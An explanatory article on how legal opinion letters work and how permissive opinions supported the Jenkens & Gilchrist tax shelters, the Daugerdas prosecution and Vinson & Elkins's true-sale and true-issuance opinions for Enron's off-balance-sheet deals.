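# Tax shelter opinion letters and the market for permissive legal opinions

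## What a legal opinion letter is and why clients pay for one

A legal opinion letter is a signed letter in which a law firm or an accounting firm states its conclusion on a legal question, for a client or others to rely on. Most are routine. Lawyers write them when companies merge, borrow or sell shares, and when a taxpayer wants to know how the tax authority will view a deal. An opinion letter doesn't bind the courts or the tax authority, but buyers rely on one to close a purchase, auditors to approve a set of accounts, and taxpayers to file a return.

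Between the late 1990s and 2008, several respected firms signed letters for plans that later ended in scandal. Clients of the Texas law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist used such letters to claim tax losses they had not suffered. Enron, the Houston energy company, used them to move debt off its balance sheet, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers used them to report short-term loans as sales. In Germany, banks and investors relied on them to collect refunds of dividend tax they had never paid. Some of the letters were fraudulent. The letter behind Lehman's trades, from the London firm Linklaters, may have been correct on the question it covered. The reasons so many letters favored the client matter beyond these cases because a company can now ask an AI agent for the same kind of sign-off.

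### The parts of a letter

*Tax Opinion Procedures and Policies* (Hall and Cummings, 2022), a set of slides by two practising tax lawyers, divides a tax opinion into four parts: an introductory statement; the facts, representations and assumptions; the legal analysis; and the conclusions. In a hypothetical example, a client has sold a company at a gain of $20 million and has since joined a partnership deal that gives her a paper loss of the same size. She wants to use the loss to offset the gain.

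The letter opens by identifying the client, the transaction and the question. The question may cover every tax issue in the deal or only one, such as whether a partnership loan counts toward what the client paid for her share. This scope matters because a letter can be correct on that one issue while the client's tax loss is disallowed on another ground.

The letter then lists the documents the lawyer has read: the partnership agreement, the loan papers, and the trade confirmations. After that it states the assumptions, which are facts or legal points the lawyer takes as given without checking. Many are harmless, such as that the signatures are genuine and the copies match the originals. Representations are statements of fact or purpose that the client or the seller supplies and the lawyer relies on. The client in the example might represent that she joined the partnership expecting a profit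 apart from any tax saving.

Much of the letter's conclusion depends on that one representation. American tax law denies the tax benefits of a transaction that lacks economic substance. To have it, a deal must change the taxpayer's position apart from tax and have a purpose other than tax. If she never expected a profit, the rest of the letter is about a deal that did not take place. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules of practice for tax advisers, now covers such representations. As Hall and Cummings summarise the 2014 version, an adviser must consider whether assumptions and representations are reasonable, and a bare representation that a business purpose exists is generally not enough.

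The reasoning applies statutes, regulations and cases to these facts. It may run to dozens of pages or be missing. Rothman, a New York tax lawyer, explains in *Tax Opinion Practice* (2011) that the strongest opinions often come in "short form", a conclusion with no analysis, presumably because the answer is clear enough not to need any. A client who expects to show the letter to a sceptical reader will want the long form, which includes the analysis.

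The letter states the lawyer's conclusion and level of confidence in it, then specifies who may rely on the letter. Usually only the addressee may. Sometimes the lawyer writes for a third party whose agreement the client needs. The letter can also limit what it may be relied on for. Rothman notes that after the Treasury tightened its rules in 2004, many practitioners added a statement to everything they wrote that nobody could use it to avoid penalties. A client who wanted protection from penalties had to ask for it and pay for it.

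### How sure the lawyer claims to be

Tax lawyers choose the word in an opinion's conclusion carefully because the possible words form a scale. The percentages in the table come mostly from *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, a client note by the tax law firm Wood LLP.

| Confidence level | Odds practitioners usually attach | Where the term comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 20% to 25%; some say one in three | Penalty regulations, with no percentage |
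| Realistic possibility of success | About one in three | A 1985 ethics opinion of the American Bar Association; the Treasury later adopted the term and then dropped it |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Statute and regulations, with no percentage |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Regulations, which fix the number |
| Should | About 60% | Custom |
| Will | Nearly certain | Custom |

Regulations still in force give a number for only one of the commonly used confidence levels, "more likely than not". It requires a greater than 50% likelihood that the position will succeed on its merits, according to the current wording quoted in The Tax Adviser, a journal for tax practitioners. The regulations only rank the two levels below it, placing substantial authority above reasonable basis. A position has substantial authority when the weight of the authorities for it is substantial in relation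 to the weight of those against it, so it can meet this standard and still be more likely to lose than win. Rothman points out that both sides of a question can have substantial authority at once.

The terms "should" and "will" come from professional practice. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, notes that each of the lower levels corresponds to a legal safe harbour from penalties, while "should" has no direct tie to the tax code or regulations. Rothman describes "should" as significantly stronger than "more likely than not" but still carrying a real risk of being wrong, and considers it one of the vaguest levels. Wood LLP puts "should" at 60%, which is a low figure for "significantly stronger". The firm also gives different figures for "reasonable basis", which it puts at one in three in *How Tax Opinions Help* and at 20% or 25% in its other note.

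All these odds assume an audit, because an adviser may not count the chance that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) never examines the return. A 55% opinion therefore means a 55% chance of winning if the case is litigated. The client knows that her actual chance of keeping the money is much higher.

### What the letter insures against

Hall and Cummings list six reasons why clients ask for tax opinions: a cautious client's wish for written reassurance, a condition in a contract, securities law requirements, accounting standards, "a version of insurance", and defence against penalties. Defence against penalties did most to create the market for shelter letters.

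If the IRS disallows the invented client's loss, she owes the tax she avoided, plus interest, even if she has an opinion letter. Section 6662 of the tax code also imposes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax for negligence, among other grounds. The penalty rises to 40% for a gross valuation misstatement, which includes claiming to have paid several times the true cost of an asset. Many shelter losses depended on such an inflated cost.

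At the 20% rate on long-term capital gains in force from 1997 to 2003, a client who claims a $20 million loss from a tax shelter saves $4 million in tax. If the IRS disallows the loss and applies the 40% penalty, she must repay the $4 million with interest and pay another $1.6 million. If she successfully uses an opinion letter to show that she acted in good faith, she still owes the tax and interest but not the penalty. Apart from interest and fees, she is then in the same position as if she had never claimed the loss. This use of an opinion letter is called penalty protection.

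The defence is reasonable cause and good faith. Under the Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.6664–4* (2014), professional advice supports it only if the adviser considered all the pertinent facts, including the taxpayer's purposes and their relative weight. The advice must not depend on unreasonable assumptions or on a representation that the taxpayer knows is unlikely to be true, such as an inaccurate statement of the taxpayer's own purposes. Under the rule as written, the most convenient representation in a shelter letter, the one about the taxpayer's purposes, was therefore also the most likely to defeat the defence.

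Corporations that buy tax shelters must meet a stricter standard to defend themselves on legal grounds against the penalty for a substantial understatement of tax. They need actual substantial authority for the tax treatment and a reasonable belief that it was more likely than not correct. An opinion can support that belief only if the adviser "unambiguously" concludes that the treatment has a better than 50% chance of being correct. Even then, the defense may fail if the corporation's part in the shelter lacked a significant business purpose, or if the corporation promised the promoter (the firm that designs and sells the shelter) to keep the tax structure confidential. These rules help explain why "more likely than not" became the working minimum for penalty protection. A letter that puts the chance at 45% might be honest and useful advice but give little protection.

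Courts apply a three-part test from the U.S. Tax Court's decision in *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2000). The taxpayer must prove that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance, that the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

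In *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r*, physicians and their practices had bought life insurance through benefit plans that insurance salesmen had formed to earn commissions. They deducted premiums far above the cost of ordinary term insurance. The court disallowed the excess and upheld 20% penalties. For one radiology practice, the IRS had set the penalty at $33,887 on a 1991 shortfall of $169,437. The physicians and practices argued that they had relied on opinion letters by tax lawyers and accountants. The court found no such letter from a competent, independent professional in the record, and no credible testimony that any of the physicians had read one. They had instead listened to an insurance agent who stood to gain from the sale. The court held that they failed every part of the test for reliance on professional advice, and an appeals court affirmed the decision in 2002.

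Under the judgment, a taxpayer's reliance on an adviser may also be unreasonable if the adviser is a promoter or has a conflict of interest that the taxpayer knew or should have known about. This was a commercial problem for anyone selling shelters, and the obvious solution was a letter from a second firm that looked independent.

Advice can protect a client from tax penalties even if it is wrong. In *Recovery Group, Inc. v. Comm'r*, a company deducted the cost of a non-compete agreement over the agreement's one-year term, and the court held that it should have spread the cost over 15 years. The company still escaped the penalty because it had reasonably relied on competent, fully informed professionals. A taxpayer who honestly consults a good adviser should not pay a penalty for the adviser's mistake, and without a rule like this few people would ask for advice.

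In *Public Accountants and the Tax Shelter Industry*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, University of Texas law professor Johnson (2003) offers illustrative odds for judging what the insurance is worth. If there is a 10% chance of an audit, a 20% chance that the auditor spots the transaction, and a 50% chance that the government's good case survives litigation, the chance of correction is 1%. Johnson argued that at those odds only a penalty of 100 times the unpaid tax would deter a purely self-interested taxpayer, and that nobody wants a penalty so large.

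The insurance theory does not explain a large fee if the invented client has only a 1% chance of losing, because the $1.6 million penalty then costs her $16,000 on average. But that chance rises once the IRS names a shelter publicly and looks for the people who bought it. If it reaches one in two, the protection is worth $800,000. A cautious client may also be paying for reassurance, which these averages leave out. Rothman writes of the taxpayer who will simply "sleep better" because an expert has endorsed the deal, and of company directors who want proof that they took care before approving it. Some buyers would never have entered a shelter without that reassurance, and for them the penalty protection was an added benefit.

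### The letter an auditor needs

In other deals, clients need an opinion because another party will not act without one. Rothman gives the example of mergers intended to be tax-free, in which the target company's duty to close almost always depends on a tax opinion. An opinion that a tax position is more likely than not to succeed also helps persuade a company's auditor, because American accounting rules since 2006 have let companies record an uncertain tax benefit only if the position meets that standard.

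Auditors had a greater need for lawyers when companies transferred assets. Suppose a company transfers $100 million of customer debts to another entity for $100 million in cash. If this is a sale, the customer debts leave the company's balance sheet and the cash replaces them. If it is a loan secured by those debts, the company keeps them on its books, adds the cash, and records a new $100 million liability. The company has the same amount of cash either way, but a loan makes it look more indebted, which lenders and rating agencies notice.

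Under the accounting rules of the period, a company could remove transferred assets from its balance sheet only if, among other conditions, its creditors could not reach them, even in bankruptcy. Whether a bankruptcy court would agree is a question of law. A true-sale opinion is a lawyer's opinion that the assets were sold outright, so the seller's creditors could not reach them. The lawyer looks at who bears the loss if the debts go bad, whether the seller can or must take the assets back, and at what price. An opinion given with 55% confidence is not enough, because the auditor needs reasonable assurance that the assets are out of reach.

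Rothman observes that a tax lawyer should give an opinion on tax law and leave the accounting conclusion to the accountants. The same division holds for a true sale, where the lawyer leaves the fairness of the accounts to the auditor, who does not judge whether the lawyer has the law right. This division may be too neat, because both can do their jobs properly without anyone asking whether the deal is really borrowing.

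Repurchase agreements, or repos, are the hardest to fit into that division. One party transfers securities for cash and agrees at the same time to buy them back on a set date at a slightly higher price. The price difference works like interest, so the deal serves as a short-term loan with the securities as collateral, although the contract may describe it as two sales.

### Honest advice and permissive opinions

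A permissive opinion supports a client's plan by reading the law, the facts or the question more favourably than a disinterested lawyer would. Advice on uncertain law isn't permissive just because it favours the client and turns out wrong. The American Bar Association's 1985 ethics opinion lets a lawyer advise a position that he expects to lose if it has a realistic possibility of success. A lawyer who thinks a position has a 35% chance of success and tells the client so has done nothing wrong. If he instead signs an opinion that it will "more likely than not" succeed, the opinion is permissive and perhaps dishonest.

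The signature on an opinion letter does not show how the adviser reached the conclusion. Tax Notes Federal's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* (2019) accepts that one competent adviser might reach "more likely than not" where another reaches "should", since weighing authorities is partly subjective however objective the adviser tries to be. Rothman describes a deeper disagreement among honest practitioners. Some reason that either a proposition or its opposite must be more likely, so a lawyer can always give a "more likely than not" opinion one way or the other. Others, including Rothman, think that some questions are too close to call and that the honest answer is sometimes "I just don't know."

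The 50% threshold is harder still to apply when a deal has three possible tax treatments. If their odds are 30%, 30% and 40%, none reaches 50%. Some practitioners get past 50% by adding together the odds of every outcome at least as good for the client as the one claimed. Rothman rejects that method, partly because it fits badly with the regulation's wording. A lawyer could adopt it in good faith, or because the client needed odds above 50%.

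It is even harder to tell when a lawyer has been permissive about the facts. The sentence "the client represents that she expected a profit" reads the same whether she volunteered it after a careful interview or the promoter typed it before meeting her. An opinion may also address only a narrow question, either to stay within a sensible budget or to avoid the question that would have defeated the plan.

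An opinion's style is only a weak clue to whether it is permissive. A column in Tax Notes warns that clients may like a one-sided opinion and find one that argues both sides "wishy-washy", although the second kind serves them better. Lawyers who write permissive opinions for a living also know this, and can include a few pages of contrary authority before siding with the client.

A reader also cannot see what checks the firm ran. Hall and Cummings report a survey of fellows of the American College of Tax Counsel, an association of senior tax lawyers. Of 76 who answered, 70 worked at firms with a formal policy for reviewing tax opinions, though only 34 of those firms had put it in writing. Fifty-five of 75 said their firms required at least two partners to approve an opinion. Only 3 of 74 said their firms varied the approval rules with the confidence level, so a "will" opinion and a "more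 likely than not" opinion usually went through the same process. The survey is small and describes firms well after the shelter years.

The best evidence of whether an opinion letter is honest advice tends to lie outside the letter, in the drafts, the fees and the number of clients who received the same text. In *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations drew a "bright line" between answering one client's question about her own transaction and developing a generic product to sell to many buyers. A letter about a single partnership might be honest advice on a hard point, but when dozens of strangers make an identical statement about their private reasons for investing, someone else probably wrote it.

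## Jenkens and Gilchrist and its shelter practice in Chicago

Lawyers in the Chicago office of Jenkens & Gilchrist designed tax shelters, sold them to wealthy individuals and signed the opinion letters supporting them. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, by contrast sold its shelters with opinion letters from outside lawyers, such as those Sidley Austin Brown & Wood wrote for the shelter called BLIPS. The Chicago practice enriched Jenkens & Gilchrist for about three years but led to the firm's collapse by 2007.

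### The hire

In 1998 Jenkens was a medium-sized Dallas firm with national ambitions. Its profits per partner were good by Texas standards but too low to attract the best lawyers from rival firms, as John Flood explains in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Paul Daugerdas, a Chicago tax lawyer and accountant, offered a way to raise profits. According to three former partners in a 2007 report on LawFuel, a legal news site, he told the firm that he sold tax shelters to wealthy clients, set his fees partly as a percentage of the tax they saved, and could bring in as much as $6 million a year. None of the firm's lawyers brought in close to that by billing hours.

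The firm's leaders therefore knew what Daugerdas sold and how he charged for it. Toby Gerber, then a partner, recalled warning a management meeting that if the firm was in danger of crossing the line, "there was no sense in going there". William Durbin Jr., a board member who later became chairman, argued that the practice would make money from the first day and was "not a terribly risky" way into Chicago. The board approved the hire unanimously. Durbin's account is easier to believe than Gerber's because it is against his own interest, whereas partners had reason after the firm's collapse to remember having had doubts.

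The board underestimated the danger. In Federal Tax Crimes' *More on the Daugerdas Case* (2011), the tax lawyer Jack Townsend doubts that the firm's managers ever counted criminal charges among the risks. As a precaution, they required Michael Cook, a respected tax partner, to give final approval to the opinions Daugerdas issued. This safeguard was weak because Daugerdas ran his practice from another city and, according to Flood, did not necessarily consider himself bound by the firm's policies.

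Daugerdas also negotiated his own pay, on terms that prosecutors later set out in a sentencing memorandum, which appears in Tax Notes' *Government Recommends Minimum 20-Year Sentence for Daugerdas* (2014). Once he had brought in $1 million in a year, he received half of any further fees up to $5 million and 70% of everything above that. Flood puts his first-year revenue at $28 million. The formula gives $18.1 million on that revenue, close to the $19.3 million that Jenkens paid him for 1999. He received $50.3 million for 2000 and $20.0 million for 2001. His previous law firm, Altheimer & Gray, had paid him about $1 million in 1998. Prosecutors put his income from shelters at $95.7 million over the whole scheme, which began before he joined Jenkens.

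In 1994 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, where Daugerdas was a partner, discovered that he had directed a $560,000 fee from a shelter deal to a friend's company. The friend testified that he had done no work for the fee and had passed all but $10,000 of it on to Daugerdas. Daugerdas called this moonlighting. Andersen made him leave but let him announce it as a resignation.

Daugerdas misled Jenkens about money too. Donna Guerin and Erwin Mayer, two tax lawyers who moved there with him, also sold shelters. When Guerin brought in a deal, the firm was entitled to half the fee and could decide how much to pay her. According to the prosecutors, she and Daugerdas secretly recorded some of her deals as his, which cut the firm's share to 30% and let him set her pay.

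### How the paired options produced a loss

Daugerdas's early shelters used short sales of Treasury securities. In 1999 he and his colleagues feared that pending legislation would defeat these shelters, so they switched to currency options. The firm sold the new design as the Short Option Strategy, among other names. The accounting firm Ernst & Young worked with Daugerdas on a version called COBRA.

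Suppose a client has sold his business and wants a loss to offset the gain. He pays a bank $10.0 million for an option that will pay him a fixed sum if a currency reaches a certain exchange rate on a certain date. At the same time, he sells the bank a nearly identical option for $9.9 million. His net cost is $0.1 million, which is the most he can lose on the pair. He then transfers both options to a partnership.

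The tax result depends on the client's basis, the amount that tax law treats him as having invested. His gain or loss on an asset is what he gets for it minus his basis in it. The bought option adds $10.0 million to his basis in the partnership. The sold option should subtract $9.9 million, because the partnership has taken over his obligation to pay the bank if the currency moves the wrong way. The shelter lawyers argued that this obligation was contingent, since it might never come due, and that the partnership rules therefore let the client ignore it when calculating his basis.

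| | Economic position | Position on the tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Option bought | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Option sold | −$9.9 million | ignored |
| Basis in the partnership | $0.1 million | $10.0 million |
| Value of his share when he leaves | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Loss | none | $9.9 million |

If the options expire worthless before the taxpayer leaves the partnership, he claims a $10.0 million loss but has lost only $0.1 million, so $9.9 million of the loss is still false. The partnership could also give him an asset, such as shares, that would take on the inflated basis and produce the loss when he sold it. At the 20% capital gains rate, a $9.9 million loss saves him $1.98 million in tax.

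The argument about contingent obligations had some literal force if the sold option was considered alone. But no client would have bought the $10.0 million option without selling the other one, and the pair had little purpose apart from tax. According to *United States v. Daugerdas* (2016), in which the Second Circuit appeals court upheld Daugerdas's conviction, clients of the option shelter had between a 4.6% and a 37.6% chance of doubling their stake, and otherwise lost all of it. Even at the best of these odds, the client in the example would have lost about $25,000 of his $100,000 on average, before fees.

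In August 2000 the IRS announced that such transactions would not produce the tax treatment clients wanted. Daugerdas and his colleagues replaced the options with a swap contract and kept selling the shelter. Of the roughly 60 clients who bought the swap version, two made a profit on the trade, including one who made $1.

### A share of the loss

In the Tax Notes memorandum from the criminal case against Daugerdas, prosecutors describe Jenkens's fees as "usually 3-6% of the tax benefit created for the clients". "Tax benefit" could mean either the loss claimed or the tax saved, and the fees would be much higher if it meant the loss. Jenkens's 2007 agreement with prosecutors does not explain how the firm set its fees.

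The totals in the memorandum show that the fee of 3% to 6% must have been a percentage of the loss, not of the tax saved. The four main shelters produced about $7.1 billion in false deductions and cost the Treasury $1.63 billion in tax. Fees of 3% to 6% of the tax would have come to between $49 million and $98 million, but Daugerdas, Mayer and Guerin alone received $142 million. The same percentages of the loss come to between $212 million and $425 million. A fee based on the loss also fits the former partners' recollection that Daugerdas charged a share of the tax savings, because at a 20% tax rate, 3% to 6% of a loss is 15% to 30% of the tax it saves.

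In December 1999, a lawyer at an outside firm, Shumaker, Loop & Kendrick, was introducing Jenkens to a family that planned to sell half of its door-making company. He proposed to Guerin by e-mail that Jenkens receive "2% of the deal" and that the client's total fee be 5%. He had earlier described the sale to her as a $450 million transaction, so Jenkens stood to earn $9 million if he meant 2% of the whole sum. The e-mail is among the findings in *Stobie Creek Investments, LLC v. The United States* (2008), a Court of Federal Claims penalty case over one of Jenkens's letters.

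Fees of 3% to 6% of the hypothetical client's $9.9 million loss would come to between $297,000 and $594,000. He could make at most $100,000 on the options, so he would be paying about three to six times his largest possible profit. That would make sense only if he were paying for the tax loss.

A percentage fee gives a lawyer more reason to endorse a plan than an hourly fee does. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns roughly the same whether she endorses a plan or advises against it, though a disappointed client may not come back. Daugerdas earned nothing from a client he advised not to proceed. If Jenkens's part of the fee was 2% of a $9.9 million loss, or $198,000, his 70% share came to about $139,000, and a loss ten times as large would have paid him ten times as much. The legal question was the same at either size, and a larger false loss gave the IRS more reason to object.

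But the percentage can't be the whole explanation. The prosecutors note that the Ernst & Young partners they charged over similar shelters received ordinary partnership pay, with no cut of client fees. Regan (2010), in *Taxes and death*, a study of Jenkens's collapse, also warns against blaming commercial pressure in general, because every firm faces it and that doesn't explain why this one gave in to it. He looks instead at the market Jenkens competed in and at why Daugerdas's practice suited the firm's ambitions so well. That approach explains the board's conduct better, since its members wanted growth and did not write the letters.

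### What the firm put in the letters

Every client who bought a shelter received a "more likely than not" opinion, which was enough for penalty protection. Paralegals or lawyers on Daugerdas's team produced the letters, and he often reviewed and signed them himself. The firm stated in the letters that the client understood the transactions and had entered into them for non-tax business reasons. Several clients testified that they had never told the firm this, that they knew little or nothing about the transactions, and that they had wanted only to cut their taxes.

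Someone at the firm suggested asking clients to sign these statements about their motives, but Daugerdas refused. Clients would have had to read the statements before signing, and some might have objected. Prosecutors argued that he refused so that he could invent the statements without that risk, which is a fair inference from the clients' testimony.

Daugerdas also disregarded two warnings about the shelters. When Jared Blanchard of Ernst & Young identified legal flaws in COBRA, Daugerdas rejected his objections on Jenkens's behalf. Later John Beery, a junior lawyer at Jenkens, told Daugerdas that a mistake in setting up another shelter, HOMER, meant none of its clients could make a profit. Daugerdas still issued opinions stating that some of the HOMER transactions had a reasonable possibility of profit.

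Under *Neonatology*, a letter from a promoter was a doubtful defence against penalties. KPMG's clients could at least point to a law firm separate from the seller, but most Jenkens clients received their letter from the firm that had designed the shelter and charged a percentage of the loss as its fee. Courts later decided in *Stobie Creek* and *American Boat* whether such clients could still escape penalties.

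The accounting firm BDO Seidman referred clients to Jenkens and helped sell the shelters, and Deutsche Bank carried out the trades. With COBRA, Daugerdas and Guerin's role was mainly to write opinion letters for Ernst & Young, an arrangement much closer to KPMG's.

Outside lawyers also reviewed some of the deals. In a closing argument that Townsend quotes in Federal Tax Crimes, Daugerdas's trial lawyer told the jury that Baker & McKenzie had approved a draft letter for one client, that White & Case had examined HOMER for Deutsche Bank, and that lawyers at Shumaker Loop had let their clients go ahead. He argued that none of them had thought the plan illegal. Townsend finds the point troubling, because if the shelters were so plainly unlawful that selling them was a crime, some capable lawyer other than the sellers should have noticed. Blanchard's objections partly answer this concern. Some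 of the outside advisers were also less independent than the jury heard, since a Shumaker Loop lawyer had proposed the fee percentages to Guerin. And a reviewer who accepted the statements about the client's motives was checking only the legal reasoning, which was the stronger part of the letter.

### The firm's admission and closure

Jenkens effectively shut down the shelter practice in about 2003, after former clients began to sue and the government opened investigations. Lawyers were already leaving the firm, which shrank from 605 lawyers in 2001 to 208 in February 2007, according to the non-prosecution agreement it signed in March 2007 with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2007).

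In a statement attached to the agreement, the firm admitted that some of its lawyers had "developed and marketed fraudulent tax shelters, with fraudulent tax opinions". It said those overseeing the Chicago practice had placed unwarranted trust in the lawyers there and failed to control them effectively. It also conceded that its public defence of the opinions had made it harder for the IRS to collect tax. The firm did not admit that its leaders had known of the fraud.

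In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge the firm over its shelter work from 1998 to 2004, and sought no fine or restitution. The agreement did not protect any of the firm's lawyers. Prosecutors cited the firm's cooperation since 2004 and its "inability to continue practicing law as a firm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Law firm to close over tax shelters*.

The IRS (2007) imposed a $76 million civil penalty on Jenkens and Gilchrist for promoting abusive and fraudulent tax shelters and for breaking the rules on registering shelters and turning over investor lists. The IRS estimated that 1,400 investors would owe interest and penalties on unpaid tax. The firm closed on 31 March 2007. Durbin told a reporter that he wished he had been more courageous.

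### From a bad opinion to a crime

Tax evasion requires the intentional violation of a known legal duty, so a lawyer who is wrong or careless about tax law does not commit it. The Second Circuit explained that to convict Daugerdas because the shelters lacked economic substance, prosecutors had to prove he knew that transactions must have economic substance and knew that these did not. The trial judge told the jury that good faith was a complete defence to every charge.

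Daugerdas had explained the rule to his clients, which showed that he knew it. On the second point, he argued that the law left open whether a client's fees counted in calculating the chance of a profit, and that he honestly believed they did not. The appeals court replied that the deals failed even without counting the fees. A government expert put the chance of profit before fees at 1% for two business partners, Coleman and Blair, and at 3% for another client, Toporek. Daugerdas had told Coleman that a profit was "highly unlikely" and would come only "if all the moons were lined up". He had also advised Coleman to focus on the profit motive if the IRS audited him, which Coleman took as a request to "stretch the truth".

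The jury also heard about a simpler fraud, the backdating of trades. Toporek had wanted $1.3 million in ordinary losses and $700,000 in capital losses, but Jenkens reversed the two figures in its instructions to the bank. The firm discovered the error in March 2002, after the tax year had ended. In April the bank carried out corrective trades and dated them 28 December 2001. Daugerdas then sent Toporek's tax preparer a new opinion letter describing the backdated trades and asked her to return the old one.

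A jury found Daugerdas guilty in 2011, but the judge ordered a new trial because a juror had lied to get onto the jury, according to the tax blog Taxgirl. Guerin pleaded guilty before the retrial and received eight years in prison. In October 2013 a second jury convicted Daugerdas on 7 of 16 counts, including conspiracy to defraud the IRS, obstruction and mail fraud.

The split verdict leaves some doubt about whether the opinions alone would have convicted him. The jury found him guilty of evading tax for Coleman, Blair and Toporek, whose trades had all been backdated, and acquitted him on six other counts of client tax evasion. It also acquitted him of evading his own taxes, although he had used the shelters to pay no income tax on more than $79 million of income from 1999 to 2001. Two jurors later told his lawyers that they thought he was guilty only of the backdating. But the full jury,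 answering a specific question on the conspiracy count, had found that he conspired to defraud the IRS through the shelters themselves.

The judge declined to reduce the sentence because of the two jurors' remarks. Prosecutors had asked for at least 20 years, and Daugerdas had asked for 24 to 30 months. In June 2014 the judge sentenced him to 15 years and ordered him to forfeit $164.7 million and repay the IRS $371 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former Jenkens & Gilchrist Attorney Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2014). The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2016. In January 2022 it rejected a challenge to the repayment order that he could have raised in the earlier appeal, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Daugerdas*.

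## Vinson and Elkins and the opinions behind Enron's deals

Vinson & Elkins, a Houston law firm, wrote opinion letters for Enron. Unlike Jenkens & Gilchrist, it did not sell tax shelters for a share of the loss, and it had a reputation for caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight*, the dean of a Houston law school described its lawyers as "on the boring, arrogant side" and said they told clients to go slow.

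Enron paid Vinson & Elkins $18.6 million in 1997 and $42.8 million in 2000, according to the *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003). The total for 1997 to 2001 was about $162 million. Batson, an Atlanta bankruptcy lawyer, investigated Enron for the bankruptcy court and filed four reports on its use of special purpose entities, which are companies or trusts that exist to carry out a particular deal. Vinson & Elkins worked on about 66 of Enron's deals with such entities.

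### How Enron sold assets and kept the risk

Enron owned businesses and investments that it could not sell quickly, but it wanted to report the cash and profit from a sale at once. It therefore transferred assets to special purpose entities, which paid with money borrowed from banks. Enron reported sales and left the bank loans off its balance sheet. Batson calls these deals FAS 140 transactions, after the American accounting rule on transfers of financial assets. He also uses the name for deals before April 2001, when a similar rule, FAS 125, applied.

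Enron kept the risk through a contract called a total return swap, in which it promised to cover the entity's loan with interest. In return, it kept most of what the asset earned or later sold for. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, understood that the swaps were unconditional promises to pay principal and interest but still let Enron classify them as derivatives.

An outside investor also had to put up at least 3% of the entity's money and stand to lose it. Otherwise Enron had to treat the entity as part of itself and put the loan back on its own books.

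Andersen also needed a lawyer's letter, because the accounting depended on whether Enron's creditors could still reach the asset. The ABA Journal's *Enron Lawyers in the Hot Seat* quotes Batson describing lawyers' willingness to write these opinions as "crucial" in practice to completing the deals. A lawyer who refused could therefore have stopped a deal, at least until Enron found another lawyer.

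### Bacchus and the $200 million that came back

In December 2000 Enron wanted a profit from its new pulp and paper trading business, and it arranged three deals over six months to get one. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes the deals in *Fishtail, Bacchus, Sundance, and Slapshot* (2003).

| Deal | Date | What happened | What Enron gained in its accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
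| Fishtail | 19 December 2000 | Enron put the trading business into a joint venture with LJM2, a fund run by its own finance chief, Andrew Fastow | The business became an investment that Enron could sell |
| Bacchus | December 2000 | A shell company bought Enron's stake for $200 million, all of it from Citigroup | $112 million of profit |
| Sundance | 1 June 2001 | Enron moved its forest products assets into a partnership with Citigroup and returned the $200 million to the bank | $20 million of profit, and more than $375 million of debt kept off the balance sheet |

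Batson's *Appendix D (Role of Citigroup and its Affiliates)* breaks down the $200 million in Bacchus. Citigroup lent the shell company $194 million, and Enron guaranteed the loan with a total return swap. Citigroup put in the other $6 million as equity, exactly the 3% that the accounting required. Enron also assured the bank orally that it would support the equity.

If the stake had later proved to be worth only $120 million, the buyer in an ordinary sale would have lost $80 million. Under the swap, Citigroup would have lost its $6 million of equity and Enron would have paid the other $74 million. If Enron also kept its oral promise, it would have borne the whole $80 million. Enron had in effect borrowed $200 million against the business, and it counted $112 million of that as profit.

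The oral promise had to stay out of the documents because a written one would have shown that the 3% was not at risk. Batson thought there was enough evidence for a jury or judge to find that Citigroup knew this, but he left them to decide how much it knew. He also found evidence of a "substantial belief" within the bank that Enron wanted the deal only for the profit and that no true sale had taken place.

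Vinson & Elkins gave a true-sale opinion in the third deal, Sundance. Just before closing, Citigroup agreed to pay $20 million for a 0.01% interest in one of the entities that Enron was moving into the partnership, then immediately put that interest into the same partnership. If the interest had been an ordinary proportional share, the price would have implied that the whole entity was worth $200 billion. It may have carried special rights, so the price doesn't establish the entity's value. Batson found evidence that Citigroup had no business purpose for owning the interest.

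According to Batson, Vinson & Elkins knew that a true-sale opinion required a valid business purpose and that this part of the deal had none. The letter let Enron report $20 million of profit. If Batson was right, the letter addressed the correct question, but its conclusion depended on a business purpose that did not exist.

### The question a true-issuance opinion left out

In other FAS 140 deals, the firm wrote a weaker letter, called a true-issuance opinion. A true-sale opinion would have had to conclude that Enron had given up control of the asset and enough of its risk, and the swaps made that conclusion hard to support.

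The weaker letter covered a different step. Enron could first move an asset into a new company, which then issued an ownership interest to the buyer. The lawyers could conclude that the new company had really issued the interest, and that the interest therefore did not belong to Enron, without concluding that Enron had given up the asset behind it.

Such a letter could be correct, but Batson criticized Vinson & Elkins for what it knew when it delivered it. He found evidence that the firm understood that these opinions did not address the critical issues under FAS 140, that Andersen was using them to support Enron's accounts, and that the deals mattered to Enron's earnings. An auditor who accepted the letter had a signed opinion from a major law firm, but not on the question that determined the accounting. Andersen's accountants could read the letters too, and Batson concluded that a jury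 could also find Andersen negligent.

FAS 140 deals made up a modest part of Enron's hidden borrowing. In November 2001 Enron told its bankers that it had $25.1 billion of obligations beyond the $13 billion of debt on its balance sheet. About $2.1 billion of that came from FAS 140 deals, compared with $4.8 billion from loans Enron had disguised as commodity trades. But the FAS 140 deals also produced profits, as Bacchus did, and they depended on lawyers' opinions.

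### What the examiner concluded about the two firms

Batson had no power to decide whether anyone was liable. He asked whether there was "sufficient evidence from which a fact-finder could conclude" that a claim was valid. A claim could meet this standard despite evidence against it, because the fact-finder, usually a jury, would weigh the evidence on both sides. His conclusions are therefore closer to a ruling that a case may go to trial than to a verdict.

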